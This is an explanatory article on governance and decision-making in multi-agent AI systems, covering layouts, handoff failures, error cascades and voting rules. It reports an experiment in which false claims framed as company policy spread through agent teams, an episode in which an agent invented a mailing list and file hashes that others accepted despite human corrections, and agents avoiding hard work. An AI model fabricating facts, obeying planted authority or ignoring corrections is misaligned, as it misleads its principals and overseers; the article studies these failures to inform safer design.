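# Governance and shared decision-making in multi-agent AI systems

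## What is a multi-agent system, and what does governing one involve?

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others know or do. In current systems, the agents are usually language models (the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that can use software tools. Companies and laboratories use these systems to write programs, search scientific data and answer customers. Governing a multi-agent system means deciding which agent may do what, who checks the work, who is responsible for the result and who can stop the system. Shared decision-making is a narrower part of the subject and covers how several agents reach one answer, for example by discussion or a vote.

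### The agent loop

A language model alone takes in text, produces more text and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a calendar, observes the outcome, and repeats. An agent arranging a meeting might open three calendars, find that one colleague is away, and try the following week. Only systems with this loop count as agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. Two layers of software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and it can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to other services.

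*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the loop in symbols. At each step the agent holds a history h, which starts with the task. The model picks the next action from that history, α = π(h). The environment returns an observation, o = E(α), and the software adds the pair (α, o) to the history, shortening the history if it becomes too long for the model to read at once. A message from another agent enters the history much as a search result does, which is how one agent influences what another does next.

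### Links between agents

Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. The simplest link is a direct message. For example, an assistant that receives a travel request might fill in a form and send it to a second agent, which books the flight. Passing on a task, result or piece of information in this way is called a handoff. In many systems, an orchestrator directs the handoffs. An orchestrator is an agent or ordinary program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Commercial coding tools use one when they start several worker agents to handle parts of a programming job at once.

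Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through shared files or memory. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a project in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents work in parallel on one codebase. All 16 ran the company's Claude model, but each counts as a separate agent because it has its own history. What one agent wrote could change what the others found when they next opened the files.

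Links of this kind are easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues point out that assistants working for different employees can interact through a shared document or calendar, so a firm can end up running a multi-agent system that nobody designed.

### Four common layouts

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four layouts, based on which agents can pass information to which others. Suppose a firm's lease is ending and it asks three agents whether it should move. One looks up rents, one works out staff commutes, and one reads the terms of the current lease. The rent agent assumes 40 desks, while the commute agent assumes 60.

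In the independent layout, each agent works alone and a program joins the three texts end to end. The program does not compare the texts or take a vote, so the finished report contains both headcounts. Agents that never affect each other hardly form a multi-agent system by the definition at the start of this section. Kim and colleagues include the layout to separate the benefit of working in parallel from the benefit of communicating.

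In the centralised layout, an orchestrator hands out the three questions and reads the answers. If the headcounts differ, it can ask one agent to correct its figure before writing the report. The workers exchange information only with the orchestrator, so it is well placed to catch errors but is also a bottleneck. If the orchestrator starts with the wrong headcount, all three workers are likely to use it too.

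The decentralised layout has nobody in charge. Each agent reads the other two drafts and may revise its own over several rounds of debate, until the group reaches a consensus. The agents will probably notice the conflict between 40 and 60 desks, but they may still agree on the wrong number.

The hybrid layout keeps the orchestrator and adds a limited number of direct exchanges between agents. For example, the commute agent can ask the rent agent which districts are affordable before working out any journeys. The orchestrator sees only the effects of these exchanges unless somebody records them.

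The layout also affects how much computing a job takes. If each of n agents takes up to k steps, the independent layout needs roughly n × k calls to the model. The centralised layout repeats that in every round and adds the orchestrator's own calls, while the decentralised layout repeats it in every round of debate. Three office agents with ten steps each need about 30 calls when they work alone and about 60 over two rounds. The number of links grows even faster when every agent can address every other, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three agents form three pairs and a thousand form 499,500, whereas one orchestrator with 999 workers needs only 999 links.

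### The governance layer

Whichever of these layouts a system uses, a governance layer determines what the agents may do. It consists of the rules, identities, permissions, checks, records and stopping powers that apply to all agents in the system. In the office example, a rule might forbid agents from contacting a landlord until a person approves. Identities would link each message to one agent and to that agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Permissions would let the lease agent read the contract but not sign a new one. Somebody would check the final report against the question the firm asked. The system would record each agent's messages, reasoning and actions, and a named manager could halt all three agents at once. Reid and colleagues add that the principal "remains accountable for the outcomes", however much of the work it delegates.

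Orchestration and governance are easy to confuse because both operate above the level of individual agents. A recent experiment at Anthropic clearly separates the two. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The orchestration was minimal. One lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

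The researchers who set up the run provided the governance. They placed each agent in a sandbox, a virtual machine with no internet access that could reach only the model, the database and the shared code, through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The researchers could have removed all of these controls without changing the lead and its helpers, or kept the controls and let the agents organise themselves without a lead.

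The two functions overlap. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, an orchestrator may be able to override a worker's answer and decide when the job is finished, both forms of control. But an orchestrator that is itself an agent also needs limits on what it may delegate, and somebody has to be able to stop it.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives another reason for rules that cover the whole group. It argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. Agents that each accept correction may not accept it as a group, and a group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Testing and approving agents one at a time would miss both problems.

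### Four practices and three settings

Reid and colleagues single out four governance practices that come under particular strain when agents interact.

| Practice | What it involves | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Working out which agent, and which principal, caused an outcome | Finding out which agent introduced the wrong headcount, and for whom it was working |
| Authorisation | Making sure that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal and within its permissions | Letting an agent arrange viewings but not pay a deposit |
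| Oversight | Keeping agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene | Giving the office manager a readable record and the power to halt the search |
| Evaluation | Establishing whether the agents and the whole system are fit for their purpose, before and during use | Trying out all three agents together on an earlier move whose outcome the firm knows |

With one agent, attribution mostly means keeping records, and authorisation mostly means keeping the agent within its permissions. Delegation, in which one agent passes another a task and the authority to carry it out, complicates both. The recipient should generally get only some of the sender's permissions, and the record has to show who passed what to whom. All four practices also depend on stable identities, since nobody can grant an agent a permission or trace an action back to it without being able to tell it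 apart from its copies.

How far an organisation can apply these practices depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation can impose its rules on every agent. For example, a company's IT help desk might use agents to sort employees' requests, route them to the right team and reset passwords. The organisation can also be a single division or team with its own authority.

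Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Some open-source software projects already work this way. Contributors choose their own coding agents, but the project's licence, contribution agreement and maintainer review govern what enters the shared code.

In an open setting, agents have no common authority. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that appeared in January 2026, lets people send agents onto the web to check in to flights or deal with companies' customer-service systems. No register lists in advance which counterparts are acceptable, so each side has to verify the other or proceed without trust.

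A firm can misjudge which setting it is in. The three office agents fall under singular governance while they deal only with people. If a landlord starts to answer their enquiries through its own agent, the system includes an agent that the firm does not control and can fail in ways that the firm's own rules cannot address.

### What language models changed

Computer scientists were studying norms and institutions for software agents decades before language models existed. Much of that work assumed that programs exchange messages in a fixed format. Kim and colleagues mention blackboard systems, in which programs post partial results to a common store, and note that this assumption limits how directly such designs carry over. Agents that run on language models often write to each other in free text, which the recipient can misread. Many are copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike.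 In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that came online together chose the same name for their working branch of the code. Designers also do not fix the agents' behaviour in advance. Reid and colleagues describe risk assessors who have to approve a system even though nobody can list everything it might do, and runs from the same starting point can end differently.

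### How widely organisations use them

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found that ordinary businesses still rarely connected agents by design in mid-2026. Firms had several agents but were not building systems to connect them, apart from the coding tools that start their own workers. Some customer-service systems passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, typically in a single handoff with the full context attached, and often only one agent was active at a time. The evidence is thin, since Reid and colleagues thank just ten people for advice on industry practice, and they call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

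A larger, year-old survey is consistent with this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) draws on responses from 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. As summarized in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents in real use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The figures do not count connected agents, but a firm that supervises one agent this closely seems unlikely to put it in charge of fifty others.

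AI laboratories run much larger systems. Martin and colleagues' 1,000 agents finished their proof in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort at the same company, with dozens of agents directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (2026) describes a joint project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research that ran agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) gives the scientific paper's figure of 1,946 agents. The number of agents is a poor guide to how closely they were linked, because agents working in parallel may never read each other's output.

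The kind of work they do may explain the gap between the laboratories and other firms. A computer can check a formal proof, and tests can catch many faults in a program, so a laboratory can let a large team of agents run and sort good results from bad at the end. An insurer settling claims has no such automatic check and answers to customers and regulators for each mistake.

Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy." Its researchers found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Companies are already training models for the easier arrangement, in which an agent takes orders from an orchestrator, and Anderson expects larger and more complex multi-agent training to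 follow.

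## What goes wrong when agents coordinate and nothing checks the whole?

Three agents advising a firm on an office move can deliver a report with two different headcounts, even when they share an owner and a goal. Each agent is honest, has no interests of its own, and does its part adequately. The fault lies in the information they pass to each other or in the lack of a check.

### The Berkeley failure taxonomy

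*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is the most widely used catalogue of such failures. It draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven popular software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A trace is the record of the agents' messages, reasoning and actions during a task. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general assistance. Expert annotators sorted the failures in 150 traces into 14 failure modes, and a language model helped to label the full collection.

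The annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they actually agreed on 94% of cases. So people can apply the categories consistently, but the label they agree on may not identify the true cause of a failure.

The 14 modes fall into three groups. One group, system design issues, accounts for about 44% of the failures. It includes disobeying the task specification, which alone makes up 11.8% of all failures. For example, the firm asks for offices within a mile of its current one, and the rent agent returns cheaper ones across town. The group also includes repeating finished steps and losing the conversation history.

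Inter-agent misalignment, which here means agents working at cross purposes, not agents with bad values, accounts for about 32% of the failures. An agent might fail to ask for clarification (6.8%), as when the commute agent assumes 60 desks because the request gave no number. An agent might also ignore another agent's input (1.9%), as when an orchestrator receives a warning about a notice deadline and leaves it out of its plan.

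The remaining 24%, roughly, are failures of task verification. Agents stop before the work is complete (6.2%), skip the check, or check the work incorrectly (9.1%). A reviewing agent might approve the office report because it has all three chapters, even though it gives two different headcounts.

These percentages are rough. They changed between revisions of the study, which is why *Maat* (2026), a proposal for automatic checks on handoffs, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure modes. They also describe old models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama.

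### What newer models still get wrong

Bad checking remains a problem with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the Berkeley failure categories to agents that carry out investigations, using three models from 2025. Wrong verdicts by a checker separated failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other failure mode.

| Model | Failed runs with an incorrect verification | Successful runs with one |
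|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap does not prove that bad checks cause failures, since a hard problem can lead to both a wrong answer and a faulty check of that answer. The last column is arguably more worrying, because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes contained a faulty check that happened not to matter. *MASIF* (2026) studies such errors, which do not decide the outcome and occur in both successful and failed runs, so a team that examines only its failures will miss the ones in successful runs.

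Reid and colleagues point out that long-range planning is especially hard to check because there is no correct answer to compare a plan against, and early errors compound with every later step.

In a chain of agents, each may assume that an earlier one has done the checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline for estimating a probability. Its later stages never checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, but the pipeline still produced a confident estimate.

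Having to coordinate can also make agents perform worse. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program, then gave both features to a single agent. Every model did worse as a pair than alone. The gap was smaller for the Qwen models, but they scored much lower when working alone, so their scores had less room to fall. Letting the agents message each other did not raise their success rate. In a further test, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

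Those results date from January 2026, and newer models can do better, as the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But that team also had a lead and an automatic proof checker, so its success does not show how much of the improvement came from the model.

Other failures depend on how engineers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their information private instead of sharing a workspace. Three of the Berkeley modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) do not arise there, because each agent holds its own context. But these teams can fail in other ways, such as never discovering that a member has the ability the task needs.

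### How a handoff loses information

Suppose the lease agent has read the firm's contract and writes a note to a second agent, which will plan the move: "The lease ends on 30 June, with an option to renew. The space suits 40 people." Both sentences are true, but the note omits two facts. The contract renews for three years unless the firm gives written notice by 31 March, and the office manager has told the lease agent that nobody may contact the landlord until she approves. Without this information, the planning agent schedules a call to the landlord for May, after the lease has already renewed.

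A structured handoff asks for the same information in required fields, and a program refuses to deliver the note while any field is empty.

| Required field | The lease agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The lease ends on 30 June |
| Deadlines | Written notice by 31 March, or the lease renews for three years |
| Restrictions, and who can lift them | No contact with the landlord until the office manager approves |
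| Assumptions | 40 desks, the current number |
| Sources | Lease, clauses 4 and 9 |
| Open questions | Does the firm expect to grow? |

The planning agent now has the March deadline. It can also identify 40 desks as an assumption and compare it with the commute agent's 60. The program can check only that the deadline field is filled in, not whether 31 March is the right date.

In *MarkovSim* (2026), agents run engineering simulations. One agent writes a problem specification, a second turns it into a simulation plan, and an engineer approves both documents. A third agent then runs the simulation from the plan. It doesn't see the specification or the other agents' working messages, so each step of the plan has to include everything needed to carry it out.

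*Maat* matches such checks to specific Berkeley failure modes. A test for missing fields addresses withheld information, and a test that the same items appear from one handoff to the next addresses ignored input. *Maat* presents these matches as conceptual and does not claim to have solved the failure modes it lists.

Engineers can make handoffs between agents progressively stricter. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares five versions of a handoff, which are a free summary, a shorter free summary, a summary with an instruction to keep the markers that limit how the next agent may use the information, a template with separate sections, and a typed form with a field for each kind of content. Distinguishing facts from limits matters because a summary can keep every fact about the lease and still omit the rule about the landlord.

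Required fields help preserve rules in handoffs between agents, but they do not fully protect them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked fixed restrictions through such handoffs. When a model shortened the handoff but kept its required fields, the restriction survived intact in 72.2% of 72 trials and lost its force in the other 27.8%. No agent took the forbidden action in any of these trials, though the true rate could still be a few per cent.

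The same experiment tested several ways that wording can weaken a rule without anyone deleting it. A summary can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. A plan or deadline placed before the instruction can make it look like a small change to work already under way. A phrase such as "the next team should confirm approval" can replace one person's duty with a check that somebody may or may not make.

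A more basic limit of required fields is that an agent can fill in only what it knows to be important. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this in artificial worlds with hidden rules, so the researchers knew exactly what there was to learn. Each agent in a chain explored for a while and then left a note for the next. Every model lost knowledge at the handoffs.

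Suppose one commute agent encounters a slow train on a Monday, dismisses it as bad luck, and leaves it out of its note. Its successor encounters another slow train on a later Monday and does the same. Neither agent can detect the pattern because neither has both observations, so each would honestly leave a "patterns found" field empty.

Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the agents wrote from the full record instead, still within 300 characters, the two strongest models regained 70% and 82% of what they had lost in the worlds where the loss was largest. This is a simple remedy where the full record exists, and it is relevant to the many systems that keep a rolling summary.

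These findings seem inconsistent with the Berkeley figures, in which withheld information makes up only 0.8% of failures. One likely reason is that an annotator can mark a fact as withheld only after noticing that the agent had it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* also warns that completion rates understate how much information is lost, because a team may finish a task despite forgetting much of what it learned.

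### The contact list that never existed

A handoff can also add a false fact, and removing it can be harder than preserving a true one. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the organisation AI Digest, produced a well-documented case in May and June 2025. Four agents, one each on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. Each had its own computer, internet access and a memory it wrote itself, and all four shared a group chat that human visitors could join.

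According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. The group now had a file whose name matched the number o3 had invented, and all four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts.

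Several people repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but they kept searching for it. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the four agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues it had written to, and o3's added some local media outlets.

AI Digest's day-by-day timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, gives a slightly different account. It says o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there. It also suggests that the belief lasted longer than four days, since it first mentions the list on day 63 of the project and quotes a staff member still correcting the agents on day 73. That correction concerned sign-up responses that the agents believed they had lost, so it may refer to a later form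 of the same belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The recap is the better source for the length of the search, but the quoted message is good evidence that the false memory lasted longer than the search did.

The staff member said the corrections failed because one agent had made the contacts up and "you all recorded it to your memory." By then the claim had several apparent sources, so an agent that doubted its own notes could ask the others and hear the same thing. AI Digest adds that o3 invented facts more often than the other agents, which tended to take its statements at face value. Agents also lean towards whatever most of their group believes, a separate problem that other experiments have studied.

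A required field for the mailing list would not have helped, since an agent could fill it with an empty file that had a convincing name. Someone needed to open the file or ask where the 93 names came from. The real sign-ups were in the event's online form. According to the timeline, Opus opened the form two days before the event and found eight sign-ups.

The event did take place, in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came, according to the recap. This was one episode with models that are now well out of date, and the agents did not accept everything they received. They ignored an illustration for the story that Gemini emailed them, and AI Digest could not explain why they had accepted the imaginary list but not the real picture.

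### When one error spreads

An error cascade is the spread of one agent's mistake through others that accept it as correct. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model it much as epidemiologists model an infection. They follow a single false claim and ask whether it spreads or dies out. The model uses these quantities:

- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim at step t.
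- **β**, the spread rate, is the probability that an agent relying on the claim passes it to a given reader in one step.
- **δ**, the correction rate, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one step, because it notices the mistake, checks a source or simply stops using it.
- **A** is a table of who reads whom. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not.
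- **ρ(A)**, the spectral radius, is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue. It condenses the pattern of links into one number, which is higher when agents have many readers who in turn have many readers.

An agent may hear the claim from several others at once, and one success is enough. While the claim is still rare, though, the chances approximately add up:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t)

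The first term is the belief that remains from the previous step, and the second is the belief that arrives from other agents. After several steps, each further step multiplies the total belief by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A). Belief in the claim grows when this factor exceeds 1, or equivalently when βρ(A) > δ.

Suppose five agents have a spread rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3. In a full mesh, each agent reads the other four, so the spectral radius is 4. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of relying on the claim, 0.7% remains after correction and 4 × 0.1 × 1% = 0.4% comes from the other agents, for a total of 1.1%. The claim therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

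In the second layout, four workers communicate only with a central orchestrator. The spectral radius of this star is √4 = 2. Suppose the orchestrator starts at 2% and each worker at 1%. The orchestrator keeps 1.4% and receives 0.4% from its workers, making 1.8%. Each worker keeps 0.7% and receives 0.2%, making 0.9%. Every figure falls to 0.9 times its starting value. The agents are equally error-prone in both layouts, and only the links between them differ.

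A claim that spreads at first does not necessarily take over, because fewer agents remain to persuade as more accept it. In the mesh above, the full equations settle at about a 22% chance that each agent relies on the claim.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The fitted correction rates were 0 for the star and 0.025 for the mesh. At those rates, an error grows in both layouts. However, the trials tracked a meaningless codeword, so the agents had nothing to correct. The correction rates were also low when the researchers fitted the model to logs of planted false claims. The rate of 0.3 in the worked example is three times the highest rate in the paper.

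A more realistic test used an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. In each of six common frameworks, the researchers put the notice in the instructions of one agent in a group of three or four. Every agent ended up relying on it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

Ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily than this, because agents treat their instructions as authoritative. The paper's attack experiments are consistent with this explanation and suggest that how official an error looks matters at least as much as which agent reads it. A bare false claim in an ordinary message reached the final product in under 12% of runs in almost every setting. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the figure rose to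 85–100% in five of the six frameworks.

In star layouts, errors spread much further when they started in the orchestrator than when they started in a worker. With the LangGraph framework, an error planted in the orchestrator reached every agent, while the same error planted in a worker produced an infection rate of 9.7%. With CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Most of the workers' errors stopped at the orchestrator, which had nothing to keep its own errors from spreading.

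The growth condition can miss errors that spread through one-way chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next and nothing flows back. The spectral radius of such a chain is zero, so the condition predicts no growth at any positive correction rate. Yet both chain frameworks in the experiment reached full infection or came close to it. An error can spread through a chain without multiplying, as long as it survives each handoff. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor, and a low value should not reassure a firm that runs a pipeline.

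### Cursor's experience with equal agents

Agents can also get in each other's way even when none of them says anything false. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran into this when it tried to have large groups of agents work on one program for weeks, as Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026).

In the first design, agents with equal rank coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock ensured that only one agent could claim a task at a time. But agents held locks too long or failed to release them. Some crashed while holding one, and some edited the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting.

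Cursor then dropped the locks. Any agent could read the file, but the system rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole program work, and the agents kept working for long periods without making progress.

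The design that replaced it gives agents separate roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and submits the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers share one codebase with few conflicts.

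More supervision did not always help. Cursor had also created an integrator, an agent to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes. The company removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

As a demonstration, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin's post describes the company's own product research and does not compare the designs on the same task. Lin also attributes much of the result to the model and the prompts. According to the post, GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long runs better than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early, and the wording of the prompts mattered more than the model or the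 harness. A month later, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reported that the models had failed in predictable ways during the browser project and that the company had built a custom harness in response.

The Fermat team also used a shared task list, under a lead agent, so such lists are not the problem in themselves. Cursor's planners fill a similar role to that lead, but its agents still drift from their goals over long runs, so the company restarts them periodically. A restart clears out false beliefs like those that kept the AI Village agents searching, but the new agents then depend entirely on what the old ones left in the code and the task list.

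## How can a group of agents make a decision together?

Suppose nine agents now advise the firm whose lease is ending. The firm can renew the lease (plan A), move to a building nearby (plan B), or move across town (plan C). Four agents rank the plans A-B-C, three rank them C-B-A, and two rank them B-C-A. A decision rule is the procedure that turns these rankings into one recommendation, and in this case the winning plan depends on which rule is used.

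### The main decision rules

Under plurality voting, each agent names one plan and the plan with the most votes wins. A gets four votes, C three and B two, so the firm renews its lease, although five of the nine agents rank A last. AI researchers usually call this method majority voting, even when the winner has less than half the votes, as A does here.

Ranked voting uses each voter's whole ranking. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of the common versions. In a Borda count with m plans, a ballot gives m − r points to the plan in position r. With three plans, a first place gets two points, a second place one, and a last place none. B has the fewest first places, with two, but it is second on the other seven ballots. It wins with 2 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 11 points, while A and C get 8 each.

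Instant runoff also starts from rankings but removes plans one at a time. The plan with the fewest first places drops out, and each of its ballots moves to the next remaining plan ranked on it. B drops out first, and both of its ballots move to C, which then beats A by five to four.

With approval voting, an agent marks every plan it finds acceptable, and the plan with the most marks wins. The rankings alone do not determine the winner, because they do not show how many of its top plans each agent finds acceptable. B wins with nine marks if every agent approves its top two plans, while A wins if every agent approves only its favourite. C wins if B's two supporters also approve C and the other seven agents approve only their favourites.

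A consensus rule requires a set level of agreement, such as two thirds (a supermajority) or everyone (unanimity). The agents discuss until enough of them support the same plan. A two-thirds rule would require six of the nine agents, but no plan has more than four supporters, so the discussion continues or ends without a decision. Somebody has to specify in advance what happens if it ends without one. If the lease renews automatically, a deadlock has the same effect as choosing A.

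In debate followed by a vote, the agents debate as in the decentralised layout, but stop after a fixed number of rounds and vote, usually by plurality. The debate can change how agents vote. If B's two supporters settle for C, for instance, C wins by five to four.

Finally, a single judge can read all the answers and choose one. The judge may be the orchestrator or a separate agent, and some designs let it write a new answer. This always produces a decision, but the group's result depends on one agent's reading of the arguments.

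### What the choice of rule means for whoever makes it

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Borda count | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Instant runoff | B drops out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
| Approval of each agent's top two | B 9, C 5, A 4 | B |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 6 needed, A has 4 | No decision |

An orchestrator that could choose the voting rule after reading the ballots could make any of the three plans win without changing a vote. It could also change the winner by controlling which plans appear on the ballot. If B is removed, the plurality winner changes from A to C, because B's two supporters prefer C to A. To guard against this, a firm should fix the rule, the list of plans and the tie-breaking method before any agent votes, and keep the ballots for recounts.

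There is a case for B here, because if the agents compared the plans in pairs, B would beat A by five to four and C by six to three, while A would lose to both B and C. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) offers some wider evidence for the Borda count. It compares voting rules by how far their choices fall short of common ground among the voters. Borda did best of the standard rules, followed by the Schulze method (which works from pairwise comparisons), instant runoff and plurality. In the tests on written statements, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random.

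*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to groups of agents. The theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. One condition is that the group's preference between two plans should not depend on a third. Plurality violates this condition when removing B reverses the order of A and C. The review concludes that no optimal way for agents to decide exists. That follows if the agents' answers express preferences. When a question has a correct answer, a designer can still ask which rule produces it most often, and Arrow's theorem does not address this.

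Agents may also misreport their preferences. Under plurality, B's two supporters get their last choice if they vote sincerely, but they can get their second choice if they both vote for C. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such opportunities exist under every deterministic rule that lets any of three or more options win and does not just follow one voter. They are harder to exploit under some rules than others. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than 100,000 neural networks were trained, and the networks learned to manipulate Borda comparatively easily but had difficulty with instant runoff. They also present a test for language models, with 600 small elections in which a program finds every ballot that would have given the voter a better result, but they do not yet report how any model performs.

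### Voting, consensus and judges compared

Designers most often choose majority voting, without testing other rules. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate among agents, which they found in searches that ended in July 2025. Of the 97 designs that specified how the group reached its result, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% used consensus. In 13.4%, a judge weighed the arguments, and most of the rest used scores, weighted votes or averages. Motger and colleagues conclude that the field adopted its usual design by convention.

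In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the decision rule and kept everything else as constant as they could. Three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model but with different expert personas, discussed questions from six standard tests. In the consensus versions, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. In the voting versions, the agents discussed for three rounds. Depending on the version, each agent then voted for one answer, ranked the answers, approved a set of them, or divided up to 25 points among them. A tie led to another round, up to a limit of five.

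With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on the three reasoning tests, and consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests. The 13.2-point average is misleading because it includes a 26.4-point gap on murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow its instructions under consensus. The gaps on the other two reasoning tests were 13.1 points for reading comprehension and 0.2 for multi-step questions. The 70-billion-parameter model did not have this problem with instructions, and its consensus score on the mysteries was slightly higher than its voting score.

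Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a master's thesis that went online in July 2026, reports the same experiments and adds a judge and a set of hard mathematics problems. It is therefore a fuller account of one study, not a second confirmation. (A summary box in the thesis swaps the findings for voting and consensus, but its tables agree with the published paper.) These are the scores with the larger model, next to a single agent that reasoned step by step:

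| Test | Single agent | Voting | Judge | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.8 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 45.9 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 56.4 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 60.9 |
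| Hard mathematics | 26.7 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 23.2 |

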